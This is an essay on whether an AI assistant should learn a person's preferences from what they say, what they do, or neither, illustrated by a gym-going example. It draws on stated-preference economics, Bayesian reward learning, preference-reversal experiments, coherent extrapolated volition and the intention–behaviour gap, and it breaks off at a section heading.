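People can also be sincere and wrong. When we are calm, we have difficulty predicting what we will do when we are tired, hungry or tempted. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap. Ana isn't tired from work on Sunday afternoon, so she may honestly underestimate how much the sofa will appeal to her on Wednesday. Encouraging her to be honest won't help if she is already telling the truth as she sees it.

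Defenders of surveys reply that real choices are often odd too. *Behavioral anomalies in contingent values and actual choices* collects anomalies that appear in both. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects stated preferences because they are inconsistent, but it does not answer the evidence that people overstate, which comes from comparing what they say with what they do.

### What the remedies achieve

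Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy. These are the main ones:

| Remedy | What researchers do | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warn people beforehand that respondents often overstate | Usually lowers stated amounts, but results are mixed in comparisons with real payments |
| Certainty scale | Ask people how sure they are and adjust for unsure answers | Largely removed the bias in one environmental study, but a wrong adjustment can make it worse |
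| Honesty priming | Have people unscramble sentences or do a word task about honesty first | Removed the bias in one food study and had no clear effect in an environmental one |
| Oath | Ask people to swear that they will answer honestly | Made no difference to stated amounts in three of four choice experiments |
| Opt-out reminder | Remind people before every question that they can choose nothing | Removed or reduced the bias in a study of novel foods |
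| Time to think | Give people a night to consider | Lowered stated amounts by up to about 40 percent in health studies |
| Starting from a real choice | Build the questions around something the person has actually chosen | Gave values of time close to those from real choices in a study of commuters |
| Consequences | Explain how the answers may affect a policy or what people pay | Made people believe more in the consequences, with mixed effects on the amounts |

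About half of the tests had no real choices to compare with people's answers. Researchers in these studies assumed that people overstate, so they counted a lower figure as an improvement. That assumption can be wrong. In one study of public hygiene programmes in Africa, people who had time to think said they would accept smaller payments than people who answered at once. Actual take-up showed that both groups' figures were too low, and that the figures from people who had time to think were less accurate.

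Cheap talk is the most popular remedy for hypothetical bias, but newer evidence for it is weak. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, found twelve articles that both tested a cheap-talk script and published its wording. The script worked in three, had mixed effects in four and didn't work in five. In one script from their wider collection, respondents read that 80 percent of people in an earlier study said they would buy a product, but only 43 percent did. The original script described the bias, explained it and asked people to answer as though the choice were real. Only about a tenth of the 172 published scripts in the review do all three, so researchers may have been testing weak versions. But Xhakollari and colleagues saw no clear link in the twelve tests between a script's success and its length or completeness.

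Making answers consequential has a better theoretical basis. If people think there is some chance that their answers will affect both a policy they care about and what they have to pay, their best strategy is to tell the truth. In practice, answers depend on which consequence people have in mind. In a study of renewable energy, people who believed more strongly that the survey would influence policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay were willing to pay less. Alfnes, Yue and Jensen proposed using people's wish to be consistent instead, by telling respondents that a round with real purchases of similar goods will follow the hypothetical one.

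Haghani and colleagues conclude that the remedies, especially in combination, are largely but not always effective. That conclusion now looks too favourable to cheap talk. Their advice to match the remedy to the cause is more useful. For example, an oath might help someone who exaggerates to look good, but it can't help Ana foresee how tired she will be.

An assistant can use some of these remedies more easily than a survey can. If Ana tells it to keep five evenings free, it will do so, and she will have to turn down other plans. Her answer then has an immediate consequence, though the effort of exercising still comes later. The assistant could ask her on a weekday after work instead of on Sunday. It could also start from what she has done and ask which of the last ten evenings she would have given up for a third visit.

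### Statements as standards

If Ana's statements still predict badly after all this, defenders can say that she wasn't making a prediction. In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If the man's list doesn't match the shopping, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. On this view, Ana's "five evenings" is like the man's list, so if she doesn't follow it, the mistake is in what she did rather than in what she said.

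We often accept that people want what they say they want, even when they act otherwise. A father who resolves to be patient with his children and then shouts at them has failed to be patient, but we wouldn't usually conclude that he never wanted to be. People may also set a target they don't expect to reach because aiming high gets them to do more. Lowering that target to match what they do would be a mistake.

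The assistant still needs forecasts for some purposes, such as deciding how many nonrefundable classes to book. For that, Ana's past two visits are probably a better guide than her stated goal of five. But the goal could still be a reason to remind her on Wednesday.

We also need a way to tell when a statement isn't a standard, or any idle remark would count as one. Ana might have got the figure from her doctor and repeat it only because it sounds sensible. Regret and accepting help are both signs that the standard is her own. If she says five every Sunday for a year but doesn't mind the evenings she misses and keeps switching off the reminders, five probably isn't her standard.

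## The case for treating words and actions as two kinds of evidence

To decide whether five evenings is Ana's own standard, the assistant has to compare what she says with what she does. Some economists and computer scientists build this comparison into systems that learn people's preferences. They assume that a preference nobody can observe directly influences both a person's statements and her choices. Other things also influence what she says and does, so the system needs a model of how each kind of evidence can mislead. It can then search for the preference that best explains all the evidence together.

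This is different from taking an average. An assistant that averaged Ana's stated five evenings and her actual two would keep 3.5 free, which would be right only if the first number was too high by exactly as much as the second was too low.

### Joint estimation in economics

Transport planners needed a method like this early on because they often have to forecast demand for services that don't exist yet. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed one in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), which analysed how commuters choose a mode of transport. They concluded that stated intentions help to predict behaviour if researchers properly correct the biases and errors in them.

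Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a Japanese railway. Four of its 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages at no extra fare, and these trains were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch to rail if more trains had them. Records of actual trips couldn't answer this, so the researchers also asked passengers to rank rail, bus and car under several hypothetical scenarios. They then modelled the value of each mode to a traveller in two ways:

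value in a real choice = shared part + part specific to real choices + noise

value in a survey answer = shared part + part specific to the survey + noise

The shared part contains the trade-offs between time and money, which the researchers assume are the same in both settings. The part specific to the survey absorbs its biases, such as a general tendency to favour one mode, and contains the effect of the extra high-grade trains, since only the survey covered them. The noise can be larger in one source than in the other. The researchers then estimate the values that make all the trips and answers together most probable. For the forecast, they leave out the survey's biases but keep the trade-offs and the effect of the extra trains.

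The researchers predicted that running 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5 to 77.4 percent, while making the rail journey a tenth faster would add only 0.2 percentage points. Their model also reproduced the existing shares almost perfectly, but they explain that it was built to match them, so the match does not test the forecast.

The assumption of shared trade-offs looks doubtful here. Using real trips alone, the researchers estimated that an hour of travel was worth about 1,500 yen to a business traveller. The survey alone gave about 400 yen, and the combined data about 560. These estimates are imprecise, but a likelihood-ratio test calculated from the paper's fit statistics also counts against the assumption. The test compares how well the model fits when both sources share their trade-offs with how well it fits when each has its own. The statistic is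 14.3, above the threshold of 7.8 for rejecting shared trade-offs at the usual 5 percent level. The test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats several answers from one person as independent.

The combined estimate is also much closer to the survey's, which supplied 434 of the 689 observations. With Ana, the imbalance would go the other way, because an assistant may have hundreds of her evenings on record and only a few of her statements. Her behaviour could then easily outweigh her words if the two didn't reflect the same preference.

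Bhat and Castelar note that joint estimation has a long history in marketing and transport. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) used it to study Californian households' preferences among cars, including electric ones. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) added ratings of people's attitudes as evidence about qualities of a service that researchers can't measure directly.

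More recent work relies on a weaker link between the two sources. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, assume only that the same hidden traits influence survey answers and real choices, not that people make the same trade-offs in both. Their example is whether poor health makes people stop working. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because people in poor health may also be less keen on work.

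Suppose poor health raises the chance of being out of work from 10 to 20 percent for people who are keen on work, and from 40 to 50 percent for everyone else. Suppose also that 80 percent of healthy people are keen, but only 20 percent of those in poor health. Then 16 percent of healthy people and 44 percent of unhealthy people will be out of work, a gap of 28 points, even though poor health raises each person's chance by only 10 points. A survey can ask people how likely they would be to work in good health and in poor health. Researchers can then compare healthy and unhealthy people who gave the same answers, and average the results over the whole population. This can work even if everyone exaggerates how much they would work, as long as people with different traits still give different answers.

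Méango and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence using an American survey of older people, which asked in 2016 how their health would affect whether they worked and recorded who was working in 2018. People's answers implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual behaviour showed a smaller effect, and using their answers to correct that estimate for hidden traits changed it little. The answers therefore seem to have exaggerated the effect in this case.

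### Words as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) develops a similar idea for robots. It treats anything a person says or does as a noisy choice from a set of options. To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know the options and what each would have led to. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that this person would rather it stopped where it was.

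The same reasoning applies to language. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so, which suggests that they want it to take another route. The meaning of Ana's "five evenings" also depends on what else she could have said. If her gym's app offers only targets of five or seven evenings, she has picked the lower one, and the assistant learns very little from her answer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that designers often have to guess which options a person was considering, and that a wrong guess can lead the robot to infer the wrong preference.

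Once every statement and action is a noisy choice, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities:

probability of all the evidence = probability of the words × probability of the actions

It calculates this product for each preference the person might have. Each kind of evidence can have its own β, the noisy-choice model's measure of reliability. Multiplying is correct only if the errors in words and actions are independent once we know the preference. For instance, whether Ana exaggerates on Sunday must not affect how likely she is to skip the gym on Wednesday.

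Combining more kinds of evidence doesn't always help in practice. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of human feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' predictions, both with equal weights and with more weight on the more certain predictions. The combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback in one simulated movement task, but no better than the average single kind in another. Averaging is cruder than the method Jeon and colleagues propose, so these results are only weak evidence against it.

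AI agents built on language models already weigh people's words against their choices, without being told how. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a person's written instructions and that person's earlier choices between lotteries. In cases where the instructions alone and the choices alone had led to different predictions, these agents followed the instructions 67 percent of the time when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 49 percent when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the two companies train their models. Someone who chooses an assistant may also be choosing, without knowing it, how much weight it gives to their instructions relative to their past choices.

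### Ana's case by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes this weighing explicit. Consider two hypotheses about Ana. Under A, she wants to exercise and often fails to go. Under B, she doesn't want to exercise. The rule is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ probability under B)

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between A and B. It assumes the probability that Ana would say she wants to go five times is 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B, since many people claim to want exercise when they don't. It also assumes the probability that she would go on any given evening is 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B.

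There are 45 ways to choose two evenings out of ten, so the probabilities of exactly two visits are:

under A: 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.121

under B: 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.194

Ana's statement multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which makes A 69 percent likely. Her two visits then multiply the odds by 0.121/0.194, or about 0.62, which lowers them to 1.40 and makes A about 58 percent likely. The visits count only slightly against A because two is between the four we would expect under A and the one we would expect under B.

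Suppose that after the ten evenings Ana pays for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices, such as a contract that fines her for every session she misses. If she would do this with a probability of 0.3 under A and 0.05 under B, the odds of A rise sixfold and A becomes about 89 percent likely. Although most people who want to exercise wouldn't sign such a contract, people who don't want to exercise would hardly ever sign one. The assistant can therefore learn more from one unusual decision than from ten ordinary evenings.

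This also gives the assistant a way to choose what to ask. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot should pick whichever kind of feedback it expects to learn most from. Asking Ana again on Sunday would probably get the same answer. Offering her a commitment device would be more useful, because A would rise from 58 to 89 percent if she accepted and fall to 51 percent if she declined.

Now take away the device and change one assumption. Suppose that people who want to exercise go on 70 percent of evenings instead of 40. Someone like that would almost never go only twice in ten evenings, so A falls to about 2 percent. Ana has said and done exactly the same things as before. The table shows how her case changes with the assumed rate of follow-through:

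| Chance of going on any evening under A | Probability of A after her statement and two visits |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 2% |

The assistant can't estimate this rate from Ana's ten evenings. It needs evidence from psychology about how often people who really want to do something go on to do it.

### The error models are assumptions too

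A critic can object that this only replaces one assumption with another. The designers no longer have to assume that Ana's words or her visits are right, but they have to assume how often each is wrong. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

More data won't necessarily help, because the assistant can become nearly certain of opposite conclusions depending on the follow-through we assume. Suppose Ana makes 20 visits in 100 evenings. The probability of A drops from 58 to 2 percent if we assume a follow-through of 0.4 under A, but rises to more than 99 percent if we assume 0.2.

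Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, reply that designers can measure people's reliability by giving a person a goal that the robot already knows, asking for feedback based on it, and estimating β from the mistakes. In simulations with noisy feedback, estimating β this way worked almost as well as knowing its true value, and much better than assuming the usual default of 1. It also helped when people's errors followed a pattern instead of being random.

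Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, because the robot then treats mistakes as strong evidence. The assistant makes this error with Ana when it assumes a follow-through of 0.7 and concludes that she almost certainly doesn't want to exercise. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side when they can't measure reliability well.

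It is much harder to measure how reliably Ana acts on her desires than to measure how reliably someone steers a simulated robot. An experimenter can tell a volunteer to avoid the red squares, but can't give Ana a desire to exercise and then count how often she acts on it. Psychologists have measured how often people carry out their intentions, but their results are averages, and Ana may be more or less reliable than most people.

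The assistant could instead treat her follow-through rate as unknown. If it gives equal weight to the six rates in the table, the probability of A is again about 58 percent, and the low rates become more likely than the high ones. This is better than assuming a single rate, but attendance under B is also uncertain. If the assistant allowed the same range of rates under both hypotheses, her visits would no longer be evidence for either one. A would then be 69 percent likely from her statement alone, or 93 percent with the commitment device. A more general theorem describes how little behaviour alone can reveal, but even in this example the visits are useful only if we already know something about how people with each preference behave.

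Reliability can also vary within one kind of evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from two sets of demonstrations. People give the first set without guidance, and before the second, the researchers direct their attention to features that the first set left unclear. The robot learns a single reward function from both sets but uses a different pattern of reliability for each. An assistant could separate Ana's evenings in the same way. Staying at home after reading a reminder is stronger evidence that she doesn't want to go than staying at home because she forgot. However, the robot's designers set the reliability levels using simulated feedback, so those levels still depend on assumptions about how people behave.

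### When the errors are related

The calculation for Ana also assumes that her errors are independent, but they may not be. Suppose she wants to impress a friend who is a personal trainer. She might then both say she wants to exercise and pay for a commitment device, even if she doesn't want to exercise.

If we keep the original probabilities but assume that only people who state the goal pay for a device, then under B, 40 in 100 people state the goal and 5 of those 40 pay, or 12.5 percent. Under A, 90 state it and 30 of those 90 pay, or about 33 percent. For someone who has already stated the goal, paying therefore multiplies the odds of A by 2.7 instead of 6, and the probability of A rises to 79 percent instead of 89.

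Ana's choices on different evenings can also be related. If she misses Monday because she has a cold, she will probably miss Tuesday as well. In an extreme case, she would do the same thing on both evenings of every pair, so ten evenings would contain only five separate choices. With a follow-through of 0.7, the probability of A would then be 16 percent instead of 2 percent. An assistant that treats related evenings as independent will therefore be too confident.

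For the rail model, Morikawa and colleagues note that if the noise in someone's survey answers is related to the noise in their real choices, the estimates will still approach the right values as the data grow, though the usual calculation will get their precision wrong. A bias that hides the differences between people is more serious than these random errors. Méango and colleagues point out that their method fails if people who dislike work want to look good and so give the same answers as people who enjoy it. Likewise, if Ana had a 0.9 probability of saying she wanted exercise whether or not she did, her statement would be worthless as evidence, and the probability of A would be 38 percent, based on her two visits alone.

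Defenders can build known links into the model, as the trainer example does. They can also look for evidence with different sources of error. If Ana buys the commitment device in secret, the wish to impress her friend can't explain the purchase.

### Whether there is one preference to find

The method also assumes that Ana's words and actions come from the same preference. But she may really want to go to the gym when she plans her week on Sunday, and want just as much to stay at home on Wednesday. Or her stated five may be a constructed preference rather than a settled one. Similarly, the rail passengers may have valued an hour at 1,500 yen all along and answered the survey badly, or they may have had different priorities when they answered and when they travelled. Méango and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's traits stay the same between the survey and the decision.

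Defenders can answer that what is hidden can be complex. Méango and colleagues allow for several traits at once, and Bayes' rule works with more than two hypotheses. The assistant could add a third, C, under which Ana wants to exercise when she plans her week but not when the evening comes. C might explain her statement, her two visits and the commitment device better than A or B does. But even if the assistant became certain of C, its designers would still have to decide which of the two wishes it should serve.

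They can also defend the hidden preference as a working assumption, to be kept only if its predictions hold. If A is right, Ana should go more often when the assistant clears her evenings. If B is right, she should fill the free time with something else. If she follows neither pattern, and her answers change with the day and the wording of the question, the assistant has little reason to keep treating her words and visits as evidence of a single preference.

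## The case for relying on neither

If Ana's answers change with the day and the wording of the question, she may not have a settled preference about the gym. Her stated five would then be a constructed preference, and some psychologists think these are common. Some philosophers think the assistant should aim at what Ana would want if she knew more and had thought harder, rather than rely on her words or actions. Some AI researchers think it should follow standards for good assistance instead of anyone's preferences.

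### Preferences that form during the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

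About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. The students had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 percent of the time.

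Random mistakes can't explain this pattern. Suppose the students truly preferred the safe bet in some share p of cases, and sometimes gave the wrong answer by accident, both when choosing and when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to produce their results, but it can't be more than 0.25. A system that treated these choices and prices as noisy signals of one preference, with independent errors, would therefore be using a model that can't fit the data.

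Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough, so someone who starts from $16 sets too high a price for the long shot. A choice has no such starting point, because people can compare the two bets directly. In a second experiment, the participants named the most they would pay for a bet, which gave lower prices for the long shots. The expected reversals fell to 51 percent but were still more common than the opposite ones, at 27 percent. The size of the possible loss affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible win affected only their prices.

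In the third experiment, which used real money, fourteen students saw each pair of bets and each single bet three times. They were reminded of their earlier answers before the third time, but eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's team pointed out the inconsistency, six of the eleven soon changed an answer, three did so after more pressure, and two refused to change any.

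In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, although he had chosen the safe bet all three times. Lichtenstein showed him that he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer and own neither bet, and she could repeat the trades for as long as he kept to his answers. He saw the problem, but thought that pricing the long shot below 400 would misstate what it was worth to him, and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

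Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested whether the result would hold outside the laboratory by setting up a game in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer and players who staked their own money. Seven of the 44 people who completed it were casino dealers. Players chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they then put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal happened in 10 percent of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the reversals they had predicted for bets that lose money on average. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because players asked high prices to get an advantage or to keep playing, since that habit would have worked against the effect with losing bets.

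Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them rank the options differently. The casino players' choices, like their prices, depended on the method, because people paid more attention to losses when choosing. A defender of combining the evidence could correct the prices for bias, much as the rail researchers did with their survey, but would have to assume that the players had a true ranking all along, which their choices showed and pricing distorted.

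The other answer is that there was no ranking until someone asked. An assistant could still calculate one, but the result would depend on its questions. If we ask Ana how many evenings out of ten she wants to exercise, she may picture an ideal week and say five. If we ask her about each evening separately, with dinner or the sofa as the alternative, she may pick the gym only twice. The assistant could combine these answers, but the result wouldn't be an estimate of anything Ana had in mind beforehand.

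Critics reply that reversals may be limited to unfamiliar tasks, such as setting a selling price for a bet. When economists had people bid for the bets in an auction, reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds with feedback most bids were consistent with choices. In another experiment, reversals disappeared when people watched the lotteries play out several times before deciding. These results suggest that people can learn from experience what they prefer, and Ana has plenty of experience of both going to the gym and staying at home.

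But reversals aren't limited to gambling. In one experiment, people favoured better consumer goods, such as a video recorder, when they considered each improvement separately, but favoured cleaner air when they had to choose between the two. Bidders who are consistent after five rounds may also have picked up their preference from the auction, rather than had it from the start. And people make many important decisions, such as choosing a career, only a few times and without quick feedback. The evidence best fits the moderate view that people have fairly settled preferences in familiar matters and form them as they go in unfamiliar ones. Ana may well know whether she prefers swimming to running but have no settled view on how many evenings a fortnight to spend exercising.

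If questions help to form preferences, an assistant's questions, reminders and default settings will affect what Ana wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They model a system whose actions change both the world and what the person wants in it. They also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. For Ana, these might be staying on the sofa, getting fit, seeing herself as sporty, and health. Weekly praise from the assistant might strengthen her view of herself as sporty without her noticing.

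Kanwal and Tran want any such change to be one the person endorses on reflection, with a good grasp of the facts and without manipulation. To check this, the assistant would still have to ask Ana and watch what she does. It would also have to allow for its own influence on her answer, which is hard to measure without knowing what she would have said without that influence.

### What a better-informed Ana would want

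LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He picks box A, but we know the diamond is in box B. If we give him box A, we respect his decision but don't help him. To help him, we ask what he would want if he knew where the diamond was.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton developed a careful version of this idea. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and situation, and reasoned without mistakes, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton thought that what is good for a person depends on what this idealised self would want the actual person to want.

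In Railton's account, the idealised self advises the actual self rather than serving as an example to copy. An Ana with perfect self-control might go to the gym five times a week. But she might advise the actual Ana, who is exhausted by Wednesday, to book three evenings and keep them. An assistant that copied the ideal Ana's own schedule would book too many sessions for the actual Ana.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to everyone, to define what an extremely powerful AI acting on behalf of humanity should aim for. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the aim as doing what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, understood themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The system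 would act only to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would predictably want the same things. Arbital recommends this aim only for a very advanced system whose designers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

One objection is that idealising a person's preferences can give more than one answer. Suppose Ana spends six months training with a running club before learning about other ways she might live. She makes friends there and comes to want five evenings. If she spends those months having long dinners with her old friends instead, she may come to want only two. She could learn the same facts about exercise and friendship either way, but her first experiences might change how much the later ones matter to her. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati also questioned whether anyone could understand all the lives open to them fully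 enough to compare those lives.

More information won't necessarily resolve this. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone has to decide what counts as full information, and that preferences alone can't settle the question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people sometimes change what they value, through drift or by their own decision, without becoming better informed. If Ana takes up the violin and gradually loses interest in sport, neither set of preferences is more rational than the other.

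Yudkowsky's approach suggests a partial answer, which is to act only where the end points agree. If different routes lead Ana to want two, three or five evenings free, they all support at least two, so the assistant can keep two free and leave the rest to her. Arbital's example of something nearly all of humanity might agree on is not wanting to be turned into paperclips. It would be important for a powerful AI to get this right, but the example shows how little the agreement might cover. This rule also gives no guidance on the remaining disagreements.

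The second objection is that nobody can observe the idealised Ana. The assistant has to predict her from what the actual Ana says and does, so any mistake in its model of the actual Ana may carry over to the idealised one. A designer could also justify almost any schedule by claiming a wiser Ana would have asked for it.

Small steps towards the ideal are easier to check. If Ana stayed at home because she thought the gym closed early, the assistant can tell her the right time and see whether she goes. It can also show her how she felt after past visits and ask her again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours models that treat people as making reasonable use of limited time and attention, and so give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. These methods use Ana's words and actions as evidence, but give some more weight than others. They become less reliable the more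 the imagined Ana differs from the real one, and under Yudkowsky's conditions she differs about as much as possible.

### Standards for an assistant

Even a perfectly informed preference only ranks options. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana prefers dinner with friends to the gym on Fridays. If a friend then suggests going for a run together, the assistant can't predict her answer unless it knows whether she cares about the company or dislikes the exercise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore argues that AI systems need to understand the reasons and values behind people's preferences.

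The paper proposes a three-stage model of decisions. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and finally acts. Ana might first rank Friday's options by health, by friendship and by rest. She may then find that health and friendship favour different options, and that she can't say which value matters more. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to rank one option higher or treat the two as equal. The paper's own example is someone choosing between risking severe poverty in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

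The paper concludes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries, people readily trade price against quality, so a system can sensibly maximise a reward function learned from their preferences. A general assistant must handle conflicts between values and preferences that change over the years, and the paper argues that it should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the person wants. When the options are hard to compare, it informs the person without pretending to know which is better. It can put the person's values ahead of a momentary request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people.

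The scheduling assistant can follow this ideal even if there is no correct number of evenings to find. It could keep free the five evenings Ana asks for, tell her that she used two last time, and ask whether she wants to change anything. It wouldn't quietly cut the number to two based on her record, or keep pressing her to go because it had calculated that a wiser Ana would.

The paper also argues that developers already train language models in roughly this way, although they describe it as learning preferences. They often ask raters how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful. The raters are then judging whether the answer meets a standard, which may have little to do with what they would like to read themselves.

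Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which represent values with more structure than preference rankings or written principles do. They criticise preference rankings for mixing values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure. They also criticise developers who write down principles such as "be helpful" and leave the language model to work out what they mean. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helpfulness could mean giving them, refusing or explaining the ideas. A thick model might record why someone holds a value and how it relates to their other values, and use this to distinguish a value from a passing urge.

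Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in deciding how to respond, and someone might answer that the reply should be compassionate. It doesn't ask which choice the chatbot should recommend, because that would mostly bring out people's political positions. An interview like this might reveal that by "health" Ana means having energy during the day rather than living as long as possible. She might then be happy with two visits and more sleep.

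Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In practice, so few papers on value alignment engage with human values that Smart and colleagues, who began their review assuming they would, had to add a question about it to their scoring scheme.

One difficulty is that someone has to choose the norms. People disagree about whether a good assistant should remind Ana once, remind her five times or leave her alone, and the meaning of "assistant" doesn't settle the question. To find out which norms people accept, designers would have to ask them or watch how they treat each other. They would face the familiar problems with both kinds of evidence, since people may say they want an honest assistant but keep using one that flatters them.

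*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* still relies on evidence from people, but argues that we should use it to work out which rules everyone affected could reasonably accept. Most users might say they would enjoy a system that writes stories copied from copyrighted books. If we only add up what people would enjoy, the system should write them, but a rule that everyone affected could reasonably accept might give the copyright holders a veto. Likewise, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, it may be better to give more weight to the people it targets than to count every rater equally. The paper proposes that the people affected negotiate such rules, and argues that they will agree on general standards more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.

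This reply answers the claim that norms are just preferences. A person can accept a rule that goes against what they would enjoy, as a novelist's readers might accept the veto. The reply is less convincing on how to identify the norms. Where people haven't agreed, the paper suggests using the norms they would agree to if they bargained. Nobody can observe that hypothetical agreement either, so it has the same weakness as the idealised Ana.

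The assistant also needs evidence about Ana herself. The paper says that a system trained to meet a standard of good assistance must still learn the preferences of each person it helps. A norm of respecting Ana's values doesn't specify what they are, and the assistant can learn them only from what she says and does. While it is unsure, the norm can guide how it acts, for example by having it ask her before it cancels the three evenings she didn't use.

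## How well stated intentions predict action

All four positions use what Ana says, if only as evidence of her values. How much weight to give her "five evenings" depends partly on how often people do what they say they intend to, which psychologists have been measuring for decades.

In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 percent of those that replied said no. In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies and found that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero.

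Ajzen and his colleague Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had often asked about one thing and measured another. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the cross‐section* that the question and the behaviour should match in target, action, context and time. LaPiere's letter was about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerks had dealt in person with one couple accompanied by a white American. Similarly, if we ask Ana whether she intends to exercise regularly and then count her gym visits next week, we will miss her Saturday swim and any exercise she does in other weeks.

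Many studies still don't match their measures of intention and behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, describe studies in which researchers ask people whether they intend to meet a guideline, such as five sessions a week, and then measure their total activity. According to *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (2025), earlier meta-analyses had not adequately tested how much matching matters. When the measures do match, it is less surprising that intentions predict behaviour, because a question like "Will you go to the gym on Wednesday after work?" is close to asking for a forecast. Ana's answer reveals little about what else she might do, but it is what an assistant needs to plan her Wednesday.

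In Ajzen's later theory of planned behaviour, an intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, on whether she thinks people who matter to her want her to do it, and on perceived behavioural control, which is how far she thinks doing it is up to her. The intention then leads to the action. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues, including Ajzen, add that people should be more likely to act on their intentions when their perceived control is high. The evidence for this is mixed. Conner and Norman's 2022 review mentions one meta-analysis in which 9 of 19 studies found the effect. In another, with 36 tests, the slope linking intentions to behaviour was 0.56 when perceived control was high and 0.42 when it was low. The results may be weak partly because people misjudge how hard things are.

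### The correlations

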